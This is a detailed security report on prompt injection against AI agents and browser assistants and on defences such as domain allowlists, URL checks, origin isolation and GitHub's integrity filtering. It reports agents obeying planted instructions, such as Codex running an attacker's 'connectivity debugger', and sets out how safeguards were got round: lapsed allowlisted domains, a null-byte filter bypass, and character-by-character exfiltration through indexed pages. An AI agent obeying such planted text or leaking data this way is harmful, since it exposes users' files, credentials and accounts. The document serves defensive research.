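The best-known case on a forum is an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant made by the AI company Perplexity. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported it in July 2025. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a comment on a Reddit post with instructions planted behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When the user opened the post and clicked the button for a summary, Comet followed the comment's instructions.

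Any Reddit user could have written the comment. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* quotes Brave as saying that the attacker doesn't need to control the website. Comet could potentially reach everything the user had logged in to. According to Tom's Hardware, the demonstrated attack could take over the user's Perplexity account. In a follow-up that Willison quotes, Brave calls the problem systemic to AI browsers and warns that summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money from a user who is signed in to a bank.

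Perplexity tried several times to fix the flaw. According to Swipe Insight, the first fix came two days after the report, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw seemed to be gone by 13 August, but further tests after Brave published on 20 August showed that the fix was still incomplete.

Hostile instructions don't have to look ordinary to work. The Reddit comment in this case told the reader to operate a browser, which is unusual on Reddit and had nothing to do with a summary. The attack worked because Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Disguise probably matters more against models trained to refuse obvious attempts.

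There is less evidence about question-and-answer sites than about issue trackers. Reddit is a discussion forum, not a question-and-answer site, and the case for rating Stack Overflow as risky rests mostly on its resemblance to places that researchers have attacked. Part of that resemblance is strong, because answers are full of commands and a coding agent that looks up an error message has good reason to try them. The agent may well have access to the user's files at the time.

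But the attacker has less control over who reads an answer. An issue in a project's tracker will reach the agent that sorts the project's issues, while an answer reaches an agent only if someone's code produces the matching error and the search engine ranks that page near the top. This might suit an attacker who would accept any victim, but it is a poor way to reach a particular company. It seems reasonable to rate question-and-answer sites as somewhat less risky than issue trackers that agents read automatically, though this judgement would be based on how the sites work, not on a count of attacks.

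### What WASP measured

The demonstrations show that individual attacks can succeed, but not how often. To measure this, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built the *WASP* benchmark on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site much like GitHub. They filled both copies with real pages and ran them on private servers, so that a hijacked agent could carry out harmful actions without hurting anyone.

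The attacker in WASP has only the powers of an ordinary member. They can open issues, write posts and add comments, but they cannot change the page's layout or someone else's comment. Evtimov and colleagues chose these limits because many earlier tests had assumed an attacker who controls the whole page. An attacker with that much control over a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent.

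The 84 tests cover 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit. These include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner and changing the email address on an account. Each goal is tested with every combination of two simple user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and two phrasings of the attack.

An attack counted as begun if a language model judged that the agent had left the user's task. It counted as complete only if the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted. Depending on the model and its setup, agents began between 16% and 86% of the attacks and completed between 0% and 17%. OpenAI's o1 began 72 attacks and completed 14, the highest figures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 began 45 and completed 3.

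Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security through incompetence". The agents often started on the attacker's task, then clicked the wrong thing or returned to the user's task. This protection is unlikely to last, because any improvement that helps an agent finish the user's task also helps it finish the attacker's. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are far more capable and also better at refusing, and WASP's original figures don't show which change matters more.

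In the main tests, the planted text mentioned the user's actual task and claimed that the attacker's steps were necessary to complete it. When the researchers replaced the mention of the actual task with the phrase "your task", the share of attacks that Sonnet 3.7 began fell from 50% to 32%, and GPT-4o's share fell from 23% to 7%. (Both models' standing instructions included a warning about planted instructions.) An attacker therefore gains from knowing why the agent is reading a page. This is easier to guess on an issue tracker, where an agent has usually come to sort, answer or fix the issue, than on a general forum.

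Hiding the goal also made the agent more likely to begin an attack. In half the tests, the planted text stated the attacker's goal openly. In the other half, it directed the agent to a link that contained the goal. Without the warning, Sonnet 3.7 began 81% of the attacks with links and 26% of the open ones. It completed none of the attacks with links, perhaps because it worked from screenshots that didn't show the whole address.

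*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) criticises WASP for being too easy on agents. An agent could post the comment a user had asked for without reading the issue's description, which contained the attack. The attacker's issue also had a conspicuous default title, "A note from a gentleman thief". In the strengthened version, the correct comment depends on whether the issue mentions data loss, so the agent has to read the description closely, and the titles match the contents. This is closer to real work on issues, where an agent can seldom ignore text written by strangers.

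*ceLLMate* (2025) argues that WASP's fixed attacks have become too weak to test defences because newer models increasingly resist them. It instead assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, and uses scripts to carry out the 12 GitLab goals directly. This tests only whether the software around the agent stops them. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) uses another modified version of WASP and reports no successful attacks against an agent that hides untrusted text from the model in charge.

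Attacks that adapt to the agent are much more effective than WASP's fixed-text attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates above 90% for adaptive attacks, and pages that fooled one agent often fooled others. This is a different benchmark with its own definition of compromise, so the figure can't be compared directly with WASP's 17%. But it suggests that the low completion rates in WASP are due in large part to weak attacks.

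WASP supports the claim that a stranger's issue or post can hijack an agent, but not that issues and posts are riskier than other text, because it includes no official pages for comparison.

### The README as a counterexample

Only people with permission to change a repository can edit its README, so READMEs would be fairly safe if open posting were what made text dangerous to an agent. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 READMEs from GitHub repositories in five programming languages. Among the setup steps of each, they inserted an instruction meant to get a private file off the user's machine. They then had an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 install the software, and counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server.

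The instructions worked in up to 85% of cases. The programming language and the instruction's position in the file made little difference. Direct commands worked better than polite suggestions, which the agent sometimes skipped as optional.

The 85% isn't directly comparable with WASP's 17%, because the tests differ in almost everything, including the agent and the number of steps the attack needed. Kao and colleagues also didn't test the same instructions in an issue. Their result does show that an attack can succeed very often in text that strangers can't edit, probably because the user has, in effect, told the agent to do what the file says. A setup step that copies a file to a server resembles the legitimate steps around it, and the agent has no other instructions for installing the program.

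Some of the smaller experiments fit this explanation. A planted step to upload a file succeeded in six of seven trials, while one to email the file to someone, which is odd during an installation, succeeded in one of seven. Kao and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that models have learned to treat email as risky. Seven trials of each are too few to tell which explanation is right.

People had trouble with the files too. Fifteen participants, mostly students with technical backgrounds, reviewed three READMEs each, and none identified a planted instruction. In 40% of the reviews, they complained about grammar or odd wording but raised no security concern. However, Kao and colleagues had asked them to look for sentences to clarify or remove, and had deliberately not mentioned security. The result is some evidence of how developers skim documentation, but reviewers who knew an attack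 was possible might have done much better.

Detectors also had trouble with commands that look ordinary. A prompt-injection scanner from the company ProtectAI flagged 30% of the clean READMEs and 30% of the altered ones, so a flag was no evidence of an attack. A scanner for executable code flagged 90% of each, since nearly every README contains some code. GPT-4o, given a short prompt asking whether the file was safe, flagged 90% of the altered files and none of the clean ones, but only 30% when the instruction was in a linked file. All of these figures are multiples of 10%, so the samples may have been small.

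The same study also shows how much the outcome depends on the agent. Kao and colleagues gave the same altered READMEs to four agent systems. All four tried to carry out the planted instruction, but only one sent the file. OpenDevin, for example, found the right file and issued the correct command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

It is still right to rate issue trackers as riskier. An attacker who wants to reach a particular project can open an issue there immediately and for free. Getting text into that project's README would require a maintainer's approval or a stolen account. Kao and colleagues consider the approval route, in which an outsider proposes a documentation change that looks harmless and the reviewers miss the planted line. Their participants' reviews suggest this could work, but it takes more effort than filing a bug report and gives the maintainers a chance to catch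 the planted line.

Anyone can create their own repository and write its README without approval. An attacker who does this only has to persuade people to use the project, for instance by promoting it on developer forums.

Here, the label "user-generated" is no longer a good guide to whether the writer is unknown. Seip and colleagues call part of a page user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. They like this definition because people and models can apply it consistently. GitHub operates github.com, so every README there is user-generated, even in the most carefully run projects. Someone who thinks of each project as its own site would say that the README is the owner's text and only the issues come from users.

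Before an agent follows an installation step, it needs to know whether the user has any reason to trust the person who wrote it, and neither classification provides that information. A user who asks for a well-known program has already decided to trust its maintainers, at least enough to run their code. If the agent just found the repository through a search, nobody has made that decision, and the README deserves about as much suspicion as a stranger's bug report.

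## Where risk by domain name fails

An agent program can't determine whether the user has reason to trust a README's author, but it does have the address the file came from. Vendors base many of their controls on addresses. Every major vendor lets customers set some form of domain allowlist, according to *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from the security company PromptArmor.

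### How a domain rule works

Suppose an agent wants to fetch a page. A program that enforces a domain allowlist goes through these steps:

1. It splits the address into parts and picks out the host, which is the full name between the scheme and the path. In `https://github.com.attacker.example/login`, the host is `github.com.attacker.example`. The owner of `attacker.example` controls it, because whoever owns a domain controls every name that ends in it.
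2. It compares the host with each entry on the list. Under an exact rule, the two must be identical. Under a parent-domain rule, the host may have further parts in front, so an entry for `github.com` covers `docs.github.com` but not `notgithub.com`.
3. If an entry matches, the program sends the request. Otherwise it blocks the request or asks the user.
4. The server may answer with a redirect, which is a direction to fetch another address instead. The program should then return to step 1 with the new address.

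Some programs accept entries more specific than a domain. GitHub lets administrators list either domains or URLs in the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent. In GitHub's example, an entry for `packages.contoso.corp` also allows `prod.packages.contoso.corp`. An entry for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` allows only addresses with that scheme and host that fall under that path, so it excludes `/project-2`.

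A rule based on domain names can fail if software misreads the address. SecurityWeek reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found a way to bypass Claude Code's network filter by inserting a null byte into a host name. Some programs treat this character as the end of a text.

When the program applies the rule correctly, though, nothing written on a page can change the outcome. The script in OpenAI's hostile bug report sends its data to httpbin.org, which isn't among the 71 domains on OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset list, so the preset would have stopped the leak even if the model had run the script.

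A list of allowed destinations also helps when the dangerous request comes from the user. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes a test in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Weighting sources by risk would not have helped, because the instruction came with the user's authority, but blocking unlisted destinations would have.

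Blocked requests can also reveal an attack. When Copilot tries to reach an unlisted address, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. But this firewall only covers commands that Copilot runs through its command-line tool, and not MCP servers, the kind of connector through which the May 2025 attack exposed private repositories.

### Reading from a domain and sending to it

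A domain list can limit what an agent reads or where it sends data. A single network firewall entry often does both, because the agent has to send a request to read a page. But an entry that is safe for one purpose may be unsafe for the other.

The ratings below are judgements based on who can write to each kind of service and who can see what arrives there.

| Kind of service | Risk in reading from it | Risk in sending to it |
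|---|---|---|
| A company's private support inbox | High, because any customer can write to it | Low, if only staff can see it |
| A model provider's API, the service through which programs use its models | Low, if it only answers the agent's own requests | High, if an outsider's account can receive uploads |
| npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages | High, because anyone can publish a package | High, because the attacker can download what the agent publishes |
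| A certificate authority's server, which lists withdrawn certificates | Low | Low |

GitHub says its firewall exists to manage the risk of exfiltration, and the recommended list lets Copilot download the software a project needs. OpenAI's preset is also for downloading dependencies. Neither company chose its entries based on whether the text there is safe for an agent to read, so using either list as a set of low source weights would be a mistake. The agent would be shown a GitHub issue unscreened, for example, because github.com is on the list.

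### Many authors and many owners under one name

A parent-domain rule for github.com covers issues opened by strangers and also gists, short texts that any GitHub user can publish on a GitHub subdomain. For *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the consulting firm Trail of Bits put false information in a gist, and the browser agents that read it claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

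A parent-domain rule can also admit machines that the domain's owner doesn't run. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes a search through the 71 domains on Codex's preset list for one that an outsider could use. The obvious candidate was azure.com, because customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can rent a machine and give it a name ending in cloudapp.azure.com.

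The blog's author reported the attack to OpenAI in June 2025. To carry it out, he rented a machine and set it up to control other computers remotely. He then planted instructions in a GitHub issue, written as steps for reproducing an error, to download and run a "connectivity debugger". When Codex investigated the issue, it downloaded the program, made it executable and ran it. The program connected to the rented machine, from which he could control Codex's machine and look through its settings.

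The issue was on github.com, the program came from githubusercontent.com, and the controlling machine used an azure.com subdomain. All three domains are on the preset list, so the attack needed no unlisted address. OpenAI removes the secrets a user has configured for Codex's cloud environment before the agent starts work, which limited the damage somewhat, but the attacker could still access the project's source code.

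OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" on the day it arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese version of the Codex documentation, still had azure.com on the list. OpenAI warns users about the risks of internet access, which they have to switch on. But someone who chooses the preset over unrestricted access probably expects it to keep strangers' servers out.

More precise entries fix part of this. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German version of its allowlist reference, mostly names individual hosts. For one kind of GitHub file, it lists 20 separate Azure storage accounts. An entry for the parent domain would have admitted every Azure customer. For Google's cloud storage, where many customers share one host, it lists particular paths.

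Even so, the Copilot list includes a wildcard for everything under githubusercontent.com, which allows files from any GitHub user. A path rule for one repository would exclude other people's projects, but it would still allow the stranger's bug report at `/org/repo/issues/123`, because GitHub puts a project's issues under the same path as its code.

### Leaving through a listed service

Redirects can carry data past a rule that checks only the first address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this in general terms, without naming a site. Many legitimate sites have addresses that forward visitors elsewhere. An attacker can use one to write a link that starts on the trusted domain but sends stolen data to the attacker's server.

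Whether this works depends on where the check takes place. A firewall that inspects each connection treats the redirect as a new request to an unlisted host and blocks it. The danger is greater when the agent program approves an address once and passes it to a separate tool that follows redirects on its own.

The attacker doesn't need a redirect if the listed service accepts uploads. PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, so a planted instruction could get an agent to publish private data there. Codex's option to allow only retrieval requests should stop that upload. But google.com is on Codex's preset list, and PromptArmor describes Google Forms addresses that contain the answers to a form's questions, which let an agent send data out in a retrieval request.

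Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could reach only approved domains, including api.anthropic.com. InfoQ reports that a malicious file caused Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The domain check allowed the upload because it went to api.anthropic.com.

Anthropic had some warning. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had demonstrated the same route for getting data out in 2025, using Claude's tool for running code. The Decoder reported the Cowork attack in January 2026, days after Cowork launched. PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Anthropic's weakest model, but the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest at the time.

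Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose account a request uses. The virtual machine's requests to the API must all pass through a proxy, which now accepts only the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine. A request with the attacker's key fails even though it goes to the right domain. This works because Anthropic runs both the agent and the API. A company that allows its agent to reach npm or Google can't easily make those services reject other people's accounts.

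An attacker can sometimes get stolen data out through a listed service without having an account there. Trail of Bits got agents to open a nonexistent subdomain of wikipedia.org whose first part was the stolen data. A computer has to look up a domain name before connecting, so anyone who can watch unencrypted lookups on the network can read the data. In another test, the agent searched Google for the stolen data together with very rare words. The attacker then saw the search in Google Search Console, which shows site owners the searches that led to their pages.

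The lookup method requires the attacker to have a position on the network, and the search method requires a page that ranks for the rare words. Even with these limits, both methods show why it is hard to certify that sending data to a domain is safe. Someone has to consider every function of the service and every record it shares with other people. Meged's attack on Claude Code leaked a secret through the same kind of channel, spelling it out in public download counts on Hugging Face.

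### Domains that change hands and text that moves

A domain rule stays in force after the facts behind it change. In 2025, the security company Noma found an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, and named it ForcedLeak. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the attack started with a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. Anyone could fill in the form, and Salesforce stored the text in the company's customer database.

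When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent read the planted instructions. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) quotes these instructions, which mix harmless questions, such as what color red and yellow make, with a request for other customers' email addresses. The last item asks for an image whose URL contains those email addresses. When the page loads the image, the email addresses are sent to the server that hosts it.

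To defend against this, Salesforce listed the hosts from which its pages could load images and other content. But Salesforce's registration of one listed domain had lapsed, so anyone could buy it. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's description of the domain as "a trusted exfiltration channel". A reputation check might also have missed the problem, because the domain had previously belonged to Salesforce.

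Salesforce bought the domain back. It also began checking the links in its agents' output against a list of trusted URLs (The Hacker News, 2025). The repaired system therefore depends on a list too, and someone has to keep confirming that Salesforce still owns the listed domains. An attacker who breaks into a listed site gets the same benefit as one who buys a lapsed domain, and neither would show up in the victim's list.

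An allowlist of sites would not have blocked the hostile text in ForcedLeak, because the agent read it from the company's own database. The database had no field showing that the text came from someone outside the company.

Text can also move between public sites when one quotes another. OpenAI's documentation includes a complete hostile bug report as a warning to developers, and Willison reproduced it on his blog, which also contains the ForcedLeak instructions. A domain rule gives a stranger's instruction the rating of whichever site quotes it.

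These copies are probably harmless, since the surrounding text explains that they are attacks. There seems to be no documented attack that relied on copying, but an attacker could still try it. A post on an obscure forum might reach a respected site through a quotation, a translation or an automatic summary, and an agent could not identify the original author from the copy's domain.

### Warnings that people stop reading

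OpenAI argues that keeping a short list of trusted sites and asking the user about everything else is not a complete solution to many of these failures. It says that people visit far more sites than anyone can list, and that frequent warnings about harmless sites can teach users to click through without thinking.

Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network, and InfoQ reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved dozens of ordinary commands in a row is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

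Anthropic responded by putting Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access. Inside it, Claude can write to the project's folder without asking and has no network access by default. Anthropic says this reduced permission requests by 84%. A later feature approves some of the remaining actions automatically, though Anthropic concedes that any defence based on probability will sometimes fail.

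Rating sources too strictly makes warnings less useful. If a developer marks every forum as dangerous and shows a warning each time the agent opens one, the warning about a real attack will look like all the others.

### OpenAI's check on exact addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a different rule for the addresses that ChatGPT and its agents fetch without asking. The rule is meant to prevent leaks in which the agent requests an address containing private data and the attacker reads that address in the server's log.

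The check relies on a crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent wants to fetch an address, OpenAI looks for exactly that address among those the crawler has recorded:

- If it is there, the agent may load it automatically.
- If it isn't, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

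An address that the crawler found independently is much less likely to contain a particular user's data, and the index almost certainly won't include one that the model has just composed from someone's emails. The check would have flagged the image address in ForcedLeak even though Salesforce's list included the domain.

The check also makes redirects less dangerous. If the first address contains no private data, the server that receives it has none from the address to pass along. The agent may still end up on the attacker's page, but the attacker learns little more than that someone visited.

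OpenAI says the check's only purpose is to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. It is not a source weight, because it doesn't guarantee that the page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. If an attacker puts up a page full of planted instructions and the crawler records it, an agent may then load it automatically. The user therefore needs some other protection against what the agent reads.

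The guarantee about leaks has a gap as well. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a way around the check, which its author first published in 2023. OpenAI acknowledges the workaround. The attacker needs 36 pages that the crawler has already recorded, one for each letter and digit. The planted instruction tells the agent to spell out the secret by visiting the matching pages in order. Each visit passes the check because the address is already public, and the attacker can then read the secret from the server's log.

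A code of 20 letters and digits would take 20 visits this way. With 1,296 pages, one for each pair of characters, it would take 10. A single visit is enough if the attacker only wants a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the user has an account at a certain bank.

The blog suggests that an agent should never fetch the same address twice in a session, or should reuse a stored copy for a few minutes. Either would disrupt the 36-page version, because most secrets repeat a character. An attacker with a larger site could get around this by preparing 36 pages for each of the 20 positions, or 720 in all. Each visit would then reveal both a character and its position, so the agent would never need to repeat an address and the order of the visits wouldn't matter. The agent would still have to follow long, strange instructions, which gives the model and any monitoring program more chances to detect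 the attack.

Another risk, according to the blog, is that OpenAI's developers may not use the check everywhere. An earlier version, from December 2023, was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps. The check will also treat a private document link or a page created an hour ago as unverified, because neither will be in the index. Honest users who work with many such links may get used to dismissing the warning.

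### How browsers separate sites

Browsers have dealt with hostile sites for decades by assuming that any site might be hostile and keeping sites apart, rather than by rating domains. Their main rule is the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another unless the second allows it. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port (a number that identifies a service on the host).

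If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the same-origin policy prevents the attacker's page from reading the account balance. The same holds if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in an iframe. An origin is narrower than a parent domain, since `https://docs.github.com` and `https://github.com` are different origins. But an origin does not include the URL's path, so all repositories and issues on github.com share one origin.

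An agent built into the browser can undo this separation. It may be able to read the bank's page and type into the attacker's, because the user can do both. The attacker's page can't read the user's bank balance directly, but it can include an instruction for the agent to copy the balance into a form.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven browsers with built-in agents handle this. They built simple test sites on separate domains, with sentences such as "My name is Alice. I like cats." They then asked each agent questions it could answer only by reading across origins. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, and these products change quickly.

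| Browser agent | Read a frame from another origin? | Read a tab from another origin? | Typed into a page when the user asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
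| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The four agents that read frames from other origins could also type, and the attack requires both abilities. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried it out on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, the outer page stole content from the page embedded in it. In another, the embedded page stole from the outer one, as a malicious advert might.

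The researchers found no working injection for the other three. When they asked the agents to do what a page instructed, Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused. The researchers did not try to write a sophisticated attack, so the refusals are weak evidence of safety. They argue that the same-origin policy in those browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

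OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection attack. That description is fair, since the study mostly shows what agents could do after an injection had succeeded. But models do sometimes follow injected instructions, and the same-origin policy is meant to work even when a page is hostile.

The study also describes a failure that requires no injection. Most of the agents save their conversations, and some draw on them later. Suppose a user visits a fake bank site that gives a false phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time, but weeks later it may remember the number without its source, and so be unable to use the domain or origin to judge whether to trust it. In the tests, ChatGPT confused which content belonged to which tab.

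### Two ways to extend origins to agents

Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents. The program keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may not send any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

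The rule is easy to enforce and requires no judgement about which sites are good, but it prevents much of what people want agents for. For example, an agent couldn't collect a recipe's ingredients from one site and add them to a shopping cart on another, because the task requires using both sites.

Google's design for Chrome allows this task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes what Google calls Agent Origin Sets. For each task, the browser keeps two sets of origins:

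- Readable origins are those whose content the model may see. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the set, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model.
- Writable origins are those where the agent may also click and type.

A separate component, which Google calls a gating function, decides which origins are relevant to the task. It receives no web content, so a page can't influence it directly. It must approve each new origin before the agent's model can visit it. Chrome also restricts the URLs that the model composes to known public ones, similar to OpenAI's check.

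In the recipe example, the agent could read the recipe site and send data only to the shop. A hostile comment under the recipe could still mislead the model, but the agent couldn't open the user's bank or send anything to the attacker's server.

This depends on the gating function correctly identifying what is relevant to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome does this and how well the process withstands malicious input. The gating function receives no web content, but it evaluates proposals from a model that does. An attacker might get that model to propose the attacker's site as a source of ingredients, which would seem relevant to the task.

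Google also started with only part of the design. Parker says the first version tracks only the writable set, so that Google can learn how the restrictions affect real tasks. That may explain why Chrome's agent still read frames from other origins in the Washington tests, several weeks after the announcement.

### A shop and its reviewers share an origin

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle. The product page has the shop's description and, below it, customer reviews. One review contains a planted instruction, such as a claim that the manufacturer has recalled this model and that buyers should order a more expensive one from the same shop. The shop's server sends the description and the review in a single document, with one scheme, host and port, so the browser treats them as having the same origin.

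Agent Origin Sets can't separate the shop's own content from a review on the same origin. The agent must read the page to find the kettle and write to it to place the order, so the shop's origin, including the review, belongs in the writable set. Trail of Bits' rule has the same limit because the conversation contains only one origin, and the agent may send requests to it, including the wrong order.

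Parker names user reviews as a route for injection, so Google knows about the problem. Google relies on other defenses to catch any harmful action that results, including a separate model that vets each proposed action and a step that asks the user to confirm before a purchase. These may well work in the kettle case, provided the user notices that the model number has changed.

Data can also leak within one origin. Trail of Bits sent a user an Instagram direct message containing planted instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages. If it had a tool for using the page, it could then send them out through Instagram's own chat. As in the GitHub attack of May 2025, everything happened on one site, so confining the agent to that origin wouldn't have prevented the leak. Trail of Bits says any site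 that shows one user's content to another has this weakness, including Slack, Reddit, GitHub and Wikipedia.

A shop could help by loading its reviews in a frame from a separate origin. The browser could then hide the reviews from the agent, or let the agent read them without treating them as part of the shop. Hiding them would not help a user who wants to know which kettle customers prefer. The reviews would also all share the new origin, so an honest customer's review and an attacker's would get the same risk rating. To rate them differently, the agent program needs to know who wrote each passage. To separate reviews from the shop's text without the shop's help, it needs to know which part of the page each passage came from.

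## Trust by author and endorsement

GitHub records who posted each issue and comment, and what that person may do in the project. An agent program can use this record to treat a maintainer's reply differently from a stranger's bug report, even when both are at the same URL. It can also raise the bug report's trust rating once a maintainer has approved it. GitHub has built two filters that work this way.

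### Lockdown mode

In December 2025, GitHub added lockdown mode to its MCP server, the connector that Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had exploited in May. When a user turns on lockdown mode, the server withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories unless their author has push access, which is permission to change the repository's code. An agent that requests a single issue by anyone else gets an error, while an agent that requests an issue's comments gets only those by people with push access. The mode does not affect private repositories.

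Push access is a sensible test because anyone who has it can already put harmful code in the project, so planting an instruction for an agent gives them few new powers, at least within that repository. The test also works against attacks that contain no instruction. GitHub points out that an attacker could flood a project with junk issues to fill an agent's context or use up its credits. Lockdown removes all of these issues, even though a detector might find nothing wrong with any one of them.

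Lockdown also hides reports from honest strangers. Suppose a program deletes someone's files, and they open an issue with the exact steps to reproduce the problem. An agent in lockdown can't read it. A maintainer can paste the report into the chat, but then the agent receives a stranger's text as the maintainer's own words. GitHub lists sorting issues, planning work and detecting spam as safe reasons to turn lockdown off, provided the workflow has other controls. Those are many of the jobs people want an agent to do on an issue tracker.

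Along with lockdown, GitHub began stripping invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. This helps against instructions that only the agent would notice, as in RoguePilot, but an attacker can also write the instruction as an ordinary sentence.

### Integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, has a more flexible filter. It gives each item an integrity level, which depends on the author association (GitHub's record of the writer's relation to the repository) and on whether a maintainer has accepted or endorsed the item. GitHub defines five levels:

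| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests that the project has merged, and commits on its main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by the repository's owner, members of the organisation that owns it, and invited collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository instead of from an outsider's copy; everything in a private repository; trusted bots and listed trusted users |
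| Unapproved | Text by past contributors and by people making their first contribution to the project |
| None | Everything else, including text by people new to GitHub or with no link to the project |
| Blocked | Anything by a user on the workflow's block list |

"Approved" is broader than lockdown's test because it includes members of the organisation who may have no push access to the repository, and a large company can have thousands of members.

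The developer chooses a minimum level for each workflow. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes every item below that level before the model receives anything, and logs what it removed. If the developer sets no minimum, the gateway uses "approved" for public repositories and applies no filter to private ones.

Maintainers can change the level of a single item. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the order in which the changes apply, and GitHub's documentation adds the refusal labels in step 5:

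1. The author association, the item's merge status and the repository's visibility set the starting level.
2. If the author is on the list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to "approved".
3. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", it rises to "approved".
4. If a qualified maintainer has reacted with a thumbs-up or a heart, it rises to "approved". This step is optional, and the developer has to switch it on.
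5. If the item has a refusal label, or a qualified maintainer has reacted with a thumbs-down, it drops to "none". Developers can choose a different level for the reaction.
6. If the author is on the block list, the gateway withholds the item whatever else applies.

Steps 2 to 4 can only raise a level, so a merged commit by a trusted user stays at "merged". Someone on both the trusted list and the block list counts as blocked.

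The table shows what happens to five items under two possible minimum levels.

| Item | Starting level | Final level | Minimum "approved" | Minimum "unapproved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merged commit | Merged | Merged | Passes | Passes |
| A maintainer's comment | Approved | Approved | Passes | Passes |
| A past contributor's issue | Unapproved | Unapproved | Removed | Passes |
| A newcomer's issue with an approval label | None | Approved | Passes | Passes |
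| A blocked user's comment | Any | Blocked | Removed | Removed |

With the stricter minimum, the newcomer's issue gets through because a maintainer has looked at it, while the past contributor's doesn't because nobody has vouched for it. If another maintainer gave the newcomer's issue a thumbs-down, it would drop to "none" and fail both tests.

The individual changes don't apply to the setup steps that some workflows run before the agent starts, for example to collect recent issues. When these steps make requests through GitHub's command-line tool, GitHub filters them only by the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories, because it works out the block list and the labels later. If a past contributor is on the block list and the minimum is "unapproved", a setup step could still collect that person's issue and save it where the agent will find it.

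### The rules for reading and writing

Integrity filtering is based on decentralized information flow control (DIFC), a method for tracking where data came from and limiting where it can go. GitHub Next explains that each agent and each piece of data carries two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records which restricted sources the data came from, and the integrity label records how far its source is trusted. "Decentralized" means different owners can define tags for their own data, without one authority ranking everything.

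Two rules govern what an agent may do:

- **Reading:** The agent's secrecy label must contain every secrecy tag on the data, and the data must have every integrity tag the agent requires.
- **Writing:** The destination must have every secrecy tag the agent carries, and the agent must have every integrity tag on the destination.

In symbols, with S for secrecy, I for integrity, and the subscripts a, r and d for the agent, the data it reads and the destination it writes to:

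reading requires S_r ⊆ S_a and I_r ⊇ I_a

writing requires S_d ⊇ S_a and I_d ⊆ I_a

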